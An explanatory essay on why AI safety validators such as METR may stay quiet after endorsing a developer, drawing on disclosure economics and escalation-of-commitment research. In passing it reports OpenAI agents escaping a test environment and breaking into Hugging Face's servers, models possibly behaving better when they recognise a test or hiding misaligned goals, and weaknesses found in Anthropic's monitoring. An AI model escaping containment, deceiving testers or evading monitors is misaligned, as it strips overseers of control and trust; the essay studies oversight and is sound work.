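# Why outside validators may stay quiet after vouching for an AI developer

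## Who vouches for AI developers, and what a later silence is

AI developers build and test their most capable models in private, so the public cannot check most of their safety claims. People rely partly on outsiders, such as testing organisations, government institutes, expert advisers, academics, and public figures whose good reputations reflect on the companies they deal with. These outsiders are validators, meaning people or bodies whose judgement or association makes others trust a developer more. An endorsement is any public act that lends a validator's credibility to a developer, such as signing a report or joining its advisory board. Validators sometimes learn of a problem after endorsing a developer, and they can lose reputation, access, income or influence if they report it.

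METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gave one such endorsement on 12 March 2026. Anthropic had written a risk report (a developer's own assessment of the dangers its models pose) about sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from such sabotage was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's argument relied partly on security and monitoring systems that would make ambitious harm difficult for the model. Two weeks later METR published a finding that bore on its own favourable verdict. One of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had discovered several new vulnerabilities.

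### Four kinds of validator

Evaluators, the outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims, make the most specific endorsements. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do similar work. Both offer technical judgement where readers cannot see the evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that publishing some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

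In return, evaluators get access to unreleased models, internal information, research material and sometimes money. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers all its outside evaluators compensation in cash or credits for its models, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some decline it, and the company states that payment never depends on the result. Government institutes also learn early about a technology on which they have to advise ministers or agencies.

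When an outsider vouches for an AI developer, readers tend to infer that somebody competent has looked and would speak up if things were bad. The second inference matters a good deal. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took some comfort from the many failures Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, but only by presuming that the company had not left out the worst ones. An evaluator with inside access is one of the few parties able to check this.

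Advisers lend their professional standing to an AI developer. OpenAI, for example, consults a Global Physician Network and an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI about mental health and users' well-being. Advisers gain influence over a widely used product and learn what the company is considering before it decides. The public may conclude that the company follows their advice, though a seat on an advisory council does not by itself give them the power to make it do so.

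Academic partners bring a university's reputation and the expectation that they will publish what they find. They may receive computing credits, access to models, data or co-authorship. Readers can learn little from a name on a joint report about who controlled the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise, staff of Kenya's institute built tasks, translated test data and were credited as co-authors, but no record shows that Kenya ran the models. The paper also discusses Whittaker's idea of "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might endanger future access, even when nobody censors them.

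Moral authorities are religious leaders, human-rights advocates and other respected figures. The public takes their association with a developer as a sign of good character and intentions more than of tested safety. In return, they gain a hearing for their own cause and some chance of influencing how the industry behaves. Few of them see test results, so a problem they discover later is more likely to involve the developer's conduct, such as a broken promise, than a fault in a model.

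### Grades of endorsement

Endorsements differ in how much they assert, and therefore in what a later discovery can contradict.

| Form | What the giver puts forward | What correcting it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The developer met a named standard on a given date | Suspending or cancelling the certificate |
| Favourable review | A reasoned verdict on a stated claim | Amending the verdict or the reasons |
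| Quotation in a launch announcement | Praise, often in general terms | Publicly taking back the praise |
| Board seat | Willingness to serve | Dissenting in public, or resigning |
| Mere association | A name beside the developer's | Asking the developer to drop the name |

Real endorsements fall between these rows. In September 2026, METR (2026) wrote a summary of its tests of another Claude model, Mythos 5.1, for Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes to describe a model's abilities and risks. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final wording, which makes the summary less than a free-standing review but much more than a quotation. Anthropic's October 2026 announcement shows a looser connection. It named the AI company Hugging Face as an organisation with which Anthropic was in early discussions about evaluation, so Anthropic was already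 getting some benefit from Hugging Face's name before Hugging Face had evaluated anything.

A loose endorsement commits its giver to little, but it can be awkward to correct. A reviewer can revise one paragraph of a written review and keep the rest, while a board member who never put a claim in writing has no text to revise. The board member may have to choose between quarreling in public and leaving, even when the problem doesn't warrant either.

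### How a narrow finding turns into general approval

METR's verdict of March 2026 covered only sabotage by Opus 4.6, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and not other harms such as fraud or bad medical advice. METR accepted the conclusion about sabotage but found "significant issues" with the rigour of the analysis behind it. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from its testers. It objected that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and that the main evidence that the model's autonomous abilities were limited was a small survey of Anthropic's own employees. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

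A sentence such as "METR agreed that the risk was very low" leaves out almost all of this. Each retelling can drop another qualifier (which risk, which model, on what date, on what evidence) without anyone stating a falsehood. A reader who knows METR as a safety organisation then assumes that the company is safe. Later verdicts could be shortened in the same way. A single sentence in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) contains both agreement that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low and the opinion that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, so a headline writer can report either half alone.

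The word "audit" makes the guess easier because, to most readers, it implies an agreed standard, as in accounting. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Developers do not make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control.

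The method of review also sets limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that reviewers of a safety argument work from documents, which describe the intended design, and that their assessment holds for one point in time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports an error that such a review could miss. In about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic accidentally exposed the model's chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning it produces on its way to an answer, to the signal that judged its behaviour. Such exposure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning a poorer guide to what the model intends. Because the exposure was unintended, a reviewer would not have learned of it from an accurate account of the intended training.

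An endorsement can also become outdated. Anthropic's sabotage report made claims about similar models in the near future as well, like the earlier report covered in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Those claims held only while certain facts, called validity conditions, stayed true. METR proposed adding one: that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. If a validity condition fails, the endorsement loses part of its support, but its published text stays the same.

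### What counts as silence after vouching

Silence after vouching means that a validator endorses a developer, later learns of a problem that would weaken the endorsement, and doesn't disclose it. If an evaluator reviewed sabotage risk and later hears of an unfair dismissal at the company, it may have a duty to speak, but staying quiet wouldn't be silence in this sense because the dismissal doesn't weaken its review.

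It can be hard to tell whether a validator's failure came before or after it vouched for a developer. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring, published on 26 March 2026, must have begun by 5 March, a week before the favourable review came out. If METR had found a serious hole on the second day and left it out of the review, the review itself would have been at fault. If it had found the hole on 20 March and withheld it to protect its next engagement, that would have been silence after vouching. Neither charge arises, because METR published, but the two failures need different remedies.

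A biased first verdict is already slanted when the validator gives it. METR's summary on Mythos 5.1 is a fair test case because Anthropic supplied most of the evidence: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of its staff. METR worked unpaid and ran a small number of its own tests. Nothing suggests that the summary was slanted. If it had been, better evidence and more independence at the start would have helped. A rule about reporting later discoveries would not have, because a verdict can be slanted even if the validator never discovers anything afterwards.

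A legal ban on publishing depends on the developer refusing permission. OpenAI's published contract excerpts class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require assessors to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI says this is to protect confidentiality and check accuracy. An assessor who finds a fault in an unreleased model, asks to publish and is refused is under a ban. One who never asks may be using the contract as an excuse. A developer can also hold a veto without using it. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing.

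A validator may also decide, for good reasons, that a finding is too weak or too dangerous to publish. Anthropic withheld five passages from the public version of its report on Opus 4.6, four labelled as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR read all five and considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound and outweighed the public's interest, and whether the missing text mattered to METR's own disagreements. It concluded that disclosure would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding, though the company could have released part of one passage with little downside.

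A harder case came in November. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Readers could not judge that evidence, but METR told them that it existed, who had removed it and why, and that much of it allowed several interpretations. A validator that stays silent after vouching gives the public none of those facts. When a validator withholds findings as too weak, a reasonable check is whether it would have withheld equally weak evidence in the developer's favour.

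### The choices that follow an endorsement

After endorsing a developer, a validator either keeps monitoring it or stops. In March 2026, METR promised to update its review if Anthropic's revised public report contained changes that materially affected METR's opinions, but it did not commit to keep studying the model. A validator that stops monitoring may never learn of a problem it could conceal, but readers continue to rely on its endorsement.

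Outside oversight also depends on people inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers, and it brought in METR to investigate. It later fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact for the inquiry. Korbak says the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI denies the firings concerned safety or speaking out. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three researchers feared OpenAI might use their removal to justify giving outside auditors much less access.

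A validator that learns of a problem can tell the developer, a regulator, or the public, or it can leave or do nothing. Telling the developer first is often sensible. During the March review, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and it dropped some objections and softened others because of the answers. One objection concerned an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking. METR downgraded it from significant to minor after Anthropic supplied further results and described a human check of the 4% of tasks that the scan had missed, and the published review records the change. A validator that raises a problem only in private is staying silent if the problem remains and it leaves its public endorsement unchanged.

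METR published an evaluation of an OpenAI model in June and later told the public and officials about the Hugging Face break-in. It released a detailed report in late August, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September. METR faced less risk than a validator that is first to disclose an incident, because OpenAI had already made the break-in public and had asked for the inquiry.

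Leaving can be the weakest active choice. If a validator leaves and the public learns neither that it left nor why, the endorsement keeps its force and the developer loses a critic who knew where to look. Doing nothing requires no announcement and usually has no deadline, so a validator who means to raise a problem can keep putting it off. An evaluator can also make several choices in turn, such as giving a developer a month to fix a security hole and then publishing. But a developer who thinks the evaluator went public too early or too harshly may end the access the evaluator needs to find later faults.

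## When speaking up costs a validator more than silence

A validator that keeps quiet about a problem also takes a risk, because someone else may uncover the problem and prove that the validator knew. A simple decision rule compares that risk with what the validator would lose by speaking up. The numbers are invented for illustration.

### A decision rule

Suppose that a validator speaks up if:

qL + B > R + A

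The validator speaks only if qL + B > R + A. The left side holds the reasons to speak. Here q is the chance that outsiders will later prove that the validator knew of the problem, L is what it would lose if they did, mainly reputation, and B is the credit it earns for candour. On the right side, R is the embarrassment of reversing its earlier judgement, and A is the access or income that the developer might take away. Solving for q, the validator speaks only if q is greater than (R + A − B)/L.

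Suppose A is 5 and B is 1. A researcher who has never endorsed the developer has nothing to reverse, so R is 0, and L might be 10. They speak if 10q + 1 is greater than 5, or when q exceeds 0.40. If they had signed a favourable review, reporting the problem would mean contradicting it, so R rises to 4. Exposure would also hurt them more because people relied on the review, so L rises to 16. The threshold becomes 8/16, or 0.50, so exposure has to seem more likely before they speak. But if the endorsement raises L to 25, the threshold drops to 8/25, or 0.32, and they are more willing to speak than if they had never endorsed the developer.

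In this example, the endorsement doubles the net cost of speaking from 4 to 8, so it encourages silence unless it also more than doubles the loss from exposure, to above 20. A signed technical review might do that, because its readers believe the signatory checked. An adviser whose name merely appears beside the company's may still find a public break embarrassing, but may have little more to lose from exposure than a stranger would, because nobody expected the adviser to check anything.

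The rule includes only the validator's own gains and losses. Many validators also care about the people a dangerous model could hurt, and someone who cares enough will speak up even when all their personal incentives favour silence. The rule is therefore better for identifying the direction of those incentives than for predicting what a particular person will do.

The chance of exposure depends partly on insiders. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) describes how the drug company GlaxoSmithKline agreed in 2012 to plead guilty and pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. The settlement arose from four employees' claims to the government that the company was concealing two internal studies.

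Speaking up can also reveal that a validator had been withholding information. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) considers a case in which investors learn bad news from another source, and managers then disclose information showing that things are less bad than investors feared. The disclosure proves that the managers had been holding something back. An evaluator would be in the same position if a rival published a flaw in a model and the evaluator responded the next morning with months of its own test data.

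However, a higher chance of leaks does not always lead to more disclosure. Schaefer (2022) finds that it makes hiding information harder for managers, but also raises the share price of a firm that has stayed silent without a leak, which makes silence more tempting. The decision rule leaves out this reward. For a validator, the reward would be the extra trust that readers place in an endorsement that has stood for a year without a scandal.

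Credit for candour may be weakest as an incentive when a validator's findings are most serious. Kellogg Insight's *Managing Managers' Reputations* describes research by Beyer and Dye, who at first expected managers concerned about their reputation to disclose more of their bad news than other managers, but still withhold the worst of it. The full analysis was more complicated. Still, if their initial expectation is roughly right for validators, one could gain much of B by admitting small faults while withholding the finding that would discredit its endorsement.

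### Why delay feeds on itself

R may rise above 4 the longer a validator stays silent, because it will have to explain why it let people go on relying on its verdict as well as why the verdict was wrong. Suppose R grows by 1 for every month of silence while L stays at 16. After four months, R is 8 and the threshold is 12/16, or 0.75. After eight months, R is 12 and the threshold is 1, so even certain exposure is no longer enough reason to speak.

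An evaluator that puts q at 0.6 would speak on the first day. It would still speak after one month, when the threshold is 0.56, but not after two months, when the threshold is 0.63, even though neither the problem nor the risk of exposure has changed. It may have had good reasons to wait, such as repeating its tests or giving the developer time to fix the problem.

An evaluator that foresaw this spiral would speak on the first day unless it had some reason to wait. One reason is the hope that it will never need to speak. Marinovic and Varas describe a model by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer in which a manager with bad news gains by waiting for a public announcement, because the announcement may turn out well enough that the manager never has to disclose. A validator might similarly hope that the next version of an AI model will make the flaw irrelevant.

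Pride can also keep a validator quiet. Halac and Kremer's *Experimenting with Career Concerns* studies managers who learn privately about a project and may put off quitting it because admitting failure would hurt their reputation. Bankers may roll over bad loans for the same reason. When managers learn from bad news, such as a default, this distortion tends to grow with the expected quality of the project. AI evaluators also learn a good deal from bad news, such as a model's escape from a test environment. If the result carries over, delays would be longest for the developers that looked safest at the start. Experiments on self-justification suggest that people also tend to stick to a verdict they have already given. Researchers have measured long delays in downgrading bonds.

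But L may also grow, since being caught in a long silence is worse than being caught in a short one. Marinovic and Varas include a case in which longer withholding costs a firm more, perhaps because more people have bought its shares at an inflated price. If R rose by 1 a month and L by 2, the threshold would stay at 0.50. If L rose by 3 a month instead, the threshold would fall to 0.43 after four months, and waiting would make the validator more willing to speak. How much L grows depends largely on whether outsiders can date the discovery. If they can prove that the validator knew but not since when, L may hardly grow, while the validator still knows how long it has waited.

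### What the public loses

The people who rely on an endorsement see only whether the validator has reported a problem. Suppose that 1,000 AI systems go through review and that 200 of them have a serious problem, a chance of 0.2. The validator finds 160 of the problems, a chance of 0.8, and misses 40. It never raises a false alarm, and it reports each problem it finds with chance s. The chance that a system has a problem, given that the validator has said nothing, is then:

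0.2(1 − 0.8s)/(1 − 0.16s)

If the validator reports everything it finds (s = 1), it is silent about 840 systems, of which 40 have a problem, so the risk that a system it is silent about has a problem is 4.8%. If it reports half of what it finds, it is silent about 920 systems, of which 120 have a problem, and the risk is 13%. If it never reports anything, it is silent about all 1,000 systems and the risk is 20%, the same as a reader would have assumed without any review.

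We can calculate values of s from the decision rule if we also assume, for simplicity, that validators' chances of exposure are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share that speaks is then 1 minus the threshold.

| Validator's position | Threshold for q | Share of known problems reported | Chance of a problem given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No endorsement | 0.40 | 0.60 | 11.5% |
| Endorsed, L = 25 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 10.2% |
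| Endorsed, L = 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.0% |
| Same, after four months | 0.75 | 0.25 | 16.7% |
| Same, after eight months | 1.00 | 0 | 20.0% |

Developers of sound systems also lose when the validator reports only half of what it finds. It stays silent about 920 systems, and although 800 of them are sound, a careful reader has to treat each one as carrying a 13% risk. A less careful reader, who assumes the validator reports everything it finds, will put the risk at only 4.8% and may use a system they would otherwise have avoided.

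### Experts who stop changing their minds

The rule takes R as given. Economists have asked why anyone should be penalized for an honest reversal, since new evidence ought to change people's minds. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) explains the penalty without assuming vanity or self-deception. In its model, a manager invests in a project over several periods while learning how profitable it is. The market cannot see how good the manager's information is, so it judges this from changes in the investment.

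In an invented example, two analysts start from a public estimate that a mine is worth 100. The first has excellent information, so she moves at once to 140 and later makes only small corrections. The second has poor information that deserves little weight, so his honest first estimate would be 110, and more revisions would follow. People who watch many analysts learn that a bold first move followed by small adjustments is a sign of talent. The second analyst therefore has a reason to make too bold a first estimate and then ignore evidence that calls for a large correction.

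Prendergast and Stole find that managers at first exaggerate their own information to look like fast learners, but eventually become too conservative and unwilling to change their investments when new information arrives. Their behavior changes because the first move abandons only the public's prior opinion, in which the manager has no stake, while later moves require the manager to admit having been wrong.

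The model suggests that an AI validator's first verdict may be too strong and that its later verdicts may change too little. METR avoided both problems in March 2026, when it hedged its favourable verdict and soon afterwards published a finding relevant to it. But METR is only one well-known nonprofit, and it may care more about a reputation for candour than a typical manager does. The model also includes only one audience, which judges only competence. An AI evaluator also faces the developer, who may prefer an agreeable evaluator to a clever one.

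The party under review can also exploit these incentives. *The Auditor's Slippery Slope* models a two-period game between a manager and an auditor who cares only about reputation in the market for audits. In this model, concern for reputation can itself lead the auditor to misreport, and a scheming manager can steer the auditor into doing so.

### When a changed report is a sign of skill

Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, shows that a reversal can also improve an expert's reputation. In Li's model, a consultant gives a client two reports on whether a project is good or bad. Before each report, the consultant privately receives a piece of evidence, or signal, and the second signal is more reliable than the first. The client then decides whether to invest, and afterwards the truth comes out. The consultant's future pay depends on how able the client then believes the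 consultant is. The consultant is either smart or mediocre, and only the consultant knows which.

If all consultants reported honestly, the client would rank those who were right both times highest, followed by those who were wrong and then right, those who were right and then wrong, and those who were wrong both times. A consultant whose second signal contradicts the first can report the change and get one of the two middle rankings, or repeat the first report and risk the lowest ranking for a chance at the highest.

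The gamble is more attractive to a consultant who trusts the second signal less. Suppose that a smart consultant's first signal is right 80% of the time and the second 95%, while a mediocre consultant's signals are right 50% and 70% of the time. When the signals conflict, the smart consultant can be 83% sure that the second is right, but the mediocre one can be only 70% sure and so has more reason to gamble. Li finds that smart consultants report the change while mediocre ones sometimes repeat their first report, provided that smart consultants' first signals are good enough and that they trust the second signal more than mediocre consultants do when the two conflict.

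Absolute skill is not enough, though. If the smart consultant starts at 90% and improves only to 92%, a conflict between the two signals leaves them just 56% sure of the second, less sure than the mediocre consultant. When smart consultants are less confident in their second signal than mediocre ones are, and their first signal is good enough, both kinds repeat the first report, and the client learns nothing from the second report.

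The presence of a few very accurate experts can make everyone else's reports less reliable. In one of Li's examples, only one consultant in a thousand is smart. A mediocre consultant's first signal is worthless, but their second is right 90% of the time. If a smart consultant's first signal is right 95% of the time, mediocre consultants whose two signals conflict still repeat their first report half of the time, in the hope of passing as smart.

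Clients value a change of mind above consistency when experts' pay rises steeply enough with their perceived ability. Pay can rise this steeply where mistakes do so much damage that clients act only on the word of an exceptionally reliable expert. Steep rewards tempt mediocre experts to gamble so often that clients become suspicious of consistency. Li gives wars and financial crises as examples, and routine demand forecasts as the opposite case. Catastrophic AI risk seems closer to wars and financial crises, which is encouraging for an evaluator that wants to correct itself.

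Li also finds, less encouragingly, that consistency always signals high ability when experts do not know their own ability. AI evaluators may often be in that position, since the lack of settled measures that Cotra pointed out makes it hard for them to know how good their tests are.

Li's model also has implications for how many reports a client should ask for. If the client asks for one report at the end, the consultant has no earlier position to defend and reports the second signal honestly, but the client loses any information the first signal could have added. Asking for two reports at the end doesn't recover that information when smart consultants improve faster, because the consultant then writes both to match the second signal. Asking for a report as each signal arrives is best when consultants will be honest in both, and it can still be best with some distortion if the client needs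 a very precise answer. A single final report is better when all consultants would otherwise repeat themselves, or when almost all of them are mediocre.

People use an AI model from the day of its release, so the public can't wait for a single final report. It has to depend on a sequence of reports, and the later ones are at risk. Li also notes that asking for only a final report may fail if the client can't forbid informal opinions beforehand. An evaluator's quotation in a launch announcement is an informal opinion of this kind.

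With a third report, a mediocre expert who has hidden one change of mind may hide the next as well, which Li calls an "escalation effect". This resembles the growth of R over time, but Li's experts anticipate it. They know that one lie is likely to lead to another and that three wrong reports would be very damaging, which can make them more honest in the second report. A validator that doesn't look ahead lacks this incentive to be honest.

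The assumption that the truth comes out is the most doubtful one for AI. A developer may retire a model before its hidden flaw does any harm, and a year without a catastrophe is almost as likely with an annual risk of one in a hundred as with one in a thousand. If nobody ever learns who was right, the expert can repeat the first report without the risk of being shown wrong twice. Li's client also pays the expert and wants an accurate answer, whereas an AI evaluator depends for access on a developer with an interest in both accuracy and a favourable result.

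### When readers should take silence as bad news

A validator's silence would do little damage if readers drew the right conclusion from it. Economists have studied this possibility in work on voluntary disclosure, usually for someone selling a product. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller is allowed to be vague but not to lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have gained by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, they take a blank label to mean an empty box. The seller foresees this and writes the true number.

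Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The buyer responds to any gap with "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer must be able to check the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows, which is a demanding condition. In a variant where the buyer can take in only a few of the pieces, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those shown.

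AI validators rarely meet these conditions. Grossman's apple seller has certainly counted the apples, but readers often don't know whether a validator has re-examined a model since endorsing it. The seller can also prove the number of apples without losing anything, while a validator may lose access by disclosing, and confidentiality terms may stop it from showing its evidence. Proving that one knows of no problem is also much harder than counting apples, so a validator that knows of none cannot easily distinguish itself from one that is hiding something.

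*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) restates the explanation: people can hide bad news by staying silent because the audience cannot tell them from people who have no news.

People can hide bad news by staying silent more easily when many others really know nothing. In Dye's 2015 model, a seller may receive an estimate of an asset's value before selling it, and discloses the estimate only if it is above a cutoff. Solving Dye's equation with no penalty for concealment shows that sellers who have an estimate withhold it about 26% of the time if 80% of sellers receive one, and about 39% of the time if only half do, because a silent seller is then more likely to have nothing to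 disclose. By this logic, an advisory council member who sees the company twice a year could easily hide bad news by staying silent, but an embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's, would find it hard.

Dye then adds a fact finder, such as a reporter or an auditor, who sometimes catches a seller withholding information and makes them compensate the buyer. Heavier damages lead to less disclosure. If sellers receive an estimate 80% of the time and expected damages equal half of the buyer's overpayment, they withhold in about 33% of cases rather than 26%. This happens because buyers will pay more for an asset if they might later collect damages, which makes silence more profitable for the seller. The effect should not arise when AI validators are held to account, because their readers buy nothing from them and expect no damages. For a validator,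 a greater loss from exposure only lowers the threshold for speaking.

In the models of Grossman, Milgrom and Dye, the audience hopes for good news and is disappointed by silence. Once a validator has vouched for a developer, readers instead watch for a warning and are reassured when none comes. Marinovic and Varas analyse a similar situation, in which a firm's value moves between high and low and only its manager can see the changes. The manager pays to announce good news but not bad news, and risks a penalty if hidden bad news reaches the public some other way. Investors therefore treat silence as a good sign, so a manager whose firm is doing well can sometimes avoid the cost of announcing it.

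This arrangement cannot work perfectly. If investors were certain that a manager with bad news would announce it on a given day, they would take silence that day as proof that all was well. The share price would jump, so a manager with bad news would want to stay silent too. In the equilibrium that Marinovic and Varas describe, managers reveal bad news only with some probability. Marinovic and Varas also consider a whistle-blower who earns a reward for proving concealment, and find that some concealment survives however large the penalty. If managers never concealed anything, the whistle-blower would have no reason to pay for an investigation.

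For AI validators, this means that the more firmly readers believe a validator would speak up, the more its silence reassures them, and the more a developer gains when the validator keeps quiet about something it knows. The penalty for silence is the part of the model most likely to be missing here. GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion, while a silent validator may face no fine and lose only some reputation. Readers who understood this would give its silence little weight, but they can't easily tell how often it reports what it finds. One remedy would be for the validator to promise a dated confirmation every few months, so that a missing one would be a warning.

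## Why people defend a verdict they have already given

The decision rule assumes that a validator knows about the problem. But the validator may have only an odd test result, which could come from a flaw in the model or in the test. If it is too quick to blame the test, it will stay silent without weighing its reputation or its access, because it believes there is nothing to disclose.

Suppose an evaluator has endorsed a model and puts the chance of a serious hidden flaw at 5%. It then gets a series of independent test results, each four times as likely if the flaw exists as if it doesn't. A newcomer who also starts at 5% and reads the results correctly would put the chance at 17% after one result, 46% after two and 77% after three. If the evaluator treats each result as only twice as likely with the flaw as without it, it will be at 30% after three results and won't pass 50% until the fifth.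 An evaluator that explains each result away before the next one arrives goes back to 5% every time and never gets past 17%.

People who have given a verdict can be slower than a newcomer to accept evidence against it because they feel responsible for the verdict, look for evidence that supports it, ask for more proof of bad news than of good news, and accept reassurance from people they know. Sticking to a verdict is not in itself a sign of bias, though. Someone who has studied a model for weeks can have good reasons for confidence that a newcomer lacks, which may justify some of the difference.

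### Responsibility for the first choice

People sometimes put more into a failing choice because they made it themselves, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research and development, while the rest learned that another officer had already chosen. Staw then told each student that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and asked them to split another $20 million between the two. Students gave a division that had done badly about $13 million if they had chosen it themselves and about $9.4 million if the other officer had. Students whose division had done well gave it slightly less than $9.4 million.

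These students were revising an earlier choice, so the result bears directly on silence after vouching. But they were deciding where to put money, not saying what they believed. A student who understood the bad news might still have gambled on a recovery.

Schoorman (1988), in *Escalation Bias in Performance Appraisals*, came closer to measuring belief by studying supervisors' ratings of about 350 clerical workers in a large public organisation. Supervisors who had helped to hire a worker and had favoured the appointment gave higher ratings than supervisors who had played no part, while those who had opposed the appointment gave lower ratings. This too is a test of later judgement, and it suggests that people defend negative verdicts as well as positive ones. A critic who has publicly dismissed an AI company may be as slow to notice an improvement as an endorser is to notice a flaw. However,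 Schoorman could not assign supervisors to workers at random, so those who favoured a candidate may simply have chosen well.

A similar doubt applies to Staw's experiment. *Preference-Based Escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) pointed out that the students who chose a division all had the one they preferred, whereas many of those who inherited a choice would have picked the other one. Once the researchers took preferences into account, responsibility made little difference, because people who inherited a choice they agreed with stuck to it about as firmly as people who had made it. If this is right, an evaluator can't solve the problem just by passing new evidence to a colleague who didn't sign the review, because that colleague may have agreed with it all along.

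Some researchers have failed to find the effect. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias: Does It Extend to Marketing?*, gave 365 people decisions about advertising and product design, and in seven comparisons found little evidence that they favoured failing projects over successful ones. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, found more support when they pooled about 35 years of research. People escalated more when they were personally responsible for the first decision, when they had already put resources into it, and when failure threatened their self-image. Most of that research is about whether people revise an earlier decision, though much of it uses role-play by students with little at stake. Professional evaluators have more pride invested in their verdicts than these students do, but also more training in testing them.

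*Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) studied real decisions at 132 Californian banks over nine years. After senior managers left, the banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. This is what one would expect if newcomers judged the loans more accurately than the people who had approved them. But a new manager also gains by declaring losses early, while the predecessor can still take the blame, so the study can't separate better judgment from self-interest. The same ambiguity would arise if a new head of an AI evaluator withdrew an endorsement that a predecessor had signed.

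### Looking for support and doubting bad news

A validator rarely receives all the relevant evidence at once, and has to decide what to look at next. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies of how people choose what to read, with nearly 8,000 participants. People preferred material that agreed with their existing views by 0.36 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Many of these studies concern general attitudes, such as political opinions, so they provide little evidence about how people revise a formal verdict.

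Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2001), in *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions*, studied a situation closer to an evaluator's. Participants made a provisional decision and then chose articles to read about it. Those who chose and read articles one at a time favoured supporting articles more strongly than those who chose from the whole list at once. An evaluator that follows a model after release also works one item at a time, deciding each month which logs to request or which test to repeat. Someone who opens the complete file a year later is better placed to choose evenly between supporting and conflicting evidence.

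People also examine bad news harder than good news. In an experiment in Ditto and Lopez's *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), students tested their own saliva for an invented enzyme deficiency, using a strip of ordinary paper that never changed colour. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The second group waited longer before accepting the result, was more likely to repeat the test, and rated it as less accurate. The students had given no earlier verdict, so the finding applies to validators only if evidence against their own reviews is unwelcome in a similar way, which seems likely.

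Each of those students could have defended the extra checking as carefulness. The bias was that they held good news to a lower standard, and an evaluator's ordinary procedures can be biased in the same way. Showing a worrying result to the developer before publishing it can bring out real further evidence, as it did in METR's March 2026 review. But if an evaluator sends only its worrying results for comment, mistakes that make a model look dangerous will get corrected more often than mistakes that make it look safe.

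### Believing one's own side

A validator's bias may affect what it privately believes as well as what it publishes. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave students the same information about a company that was up for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one of them. The auditors first gave a valuation for their client's use, then a private estimate of what impartial experts would say, which earned them money if it was accurate. Auditors for sellers gave higher figures than auditors for buyers, in private as well as in public. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) put the gap at about 30% in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*.

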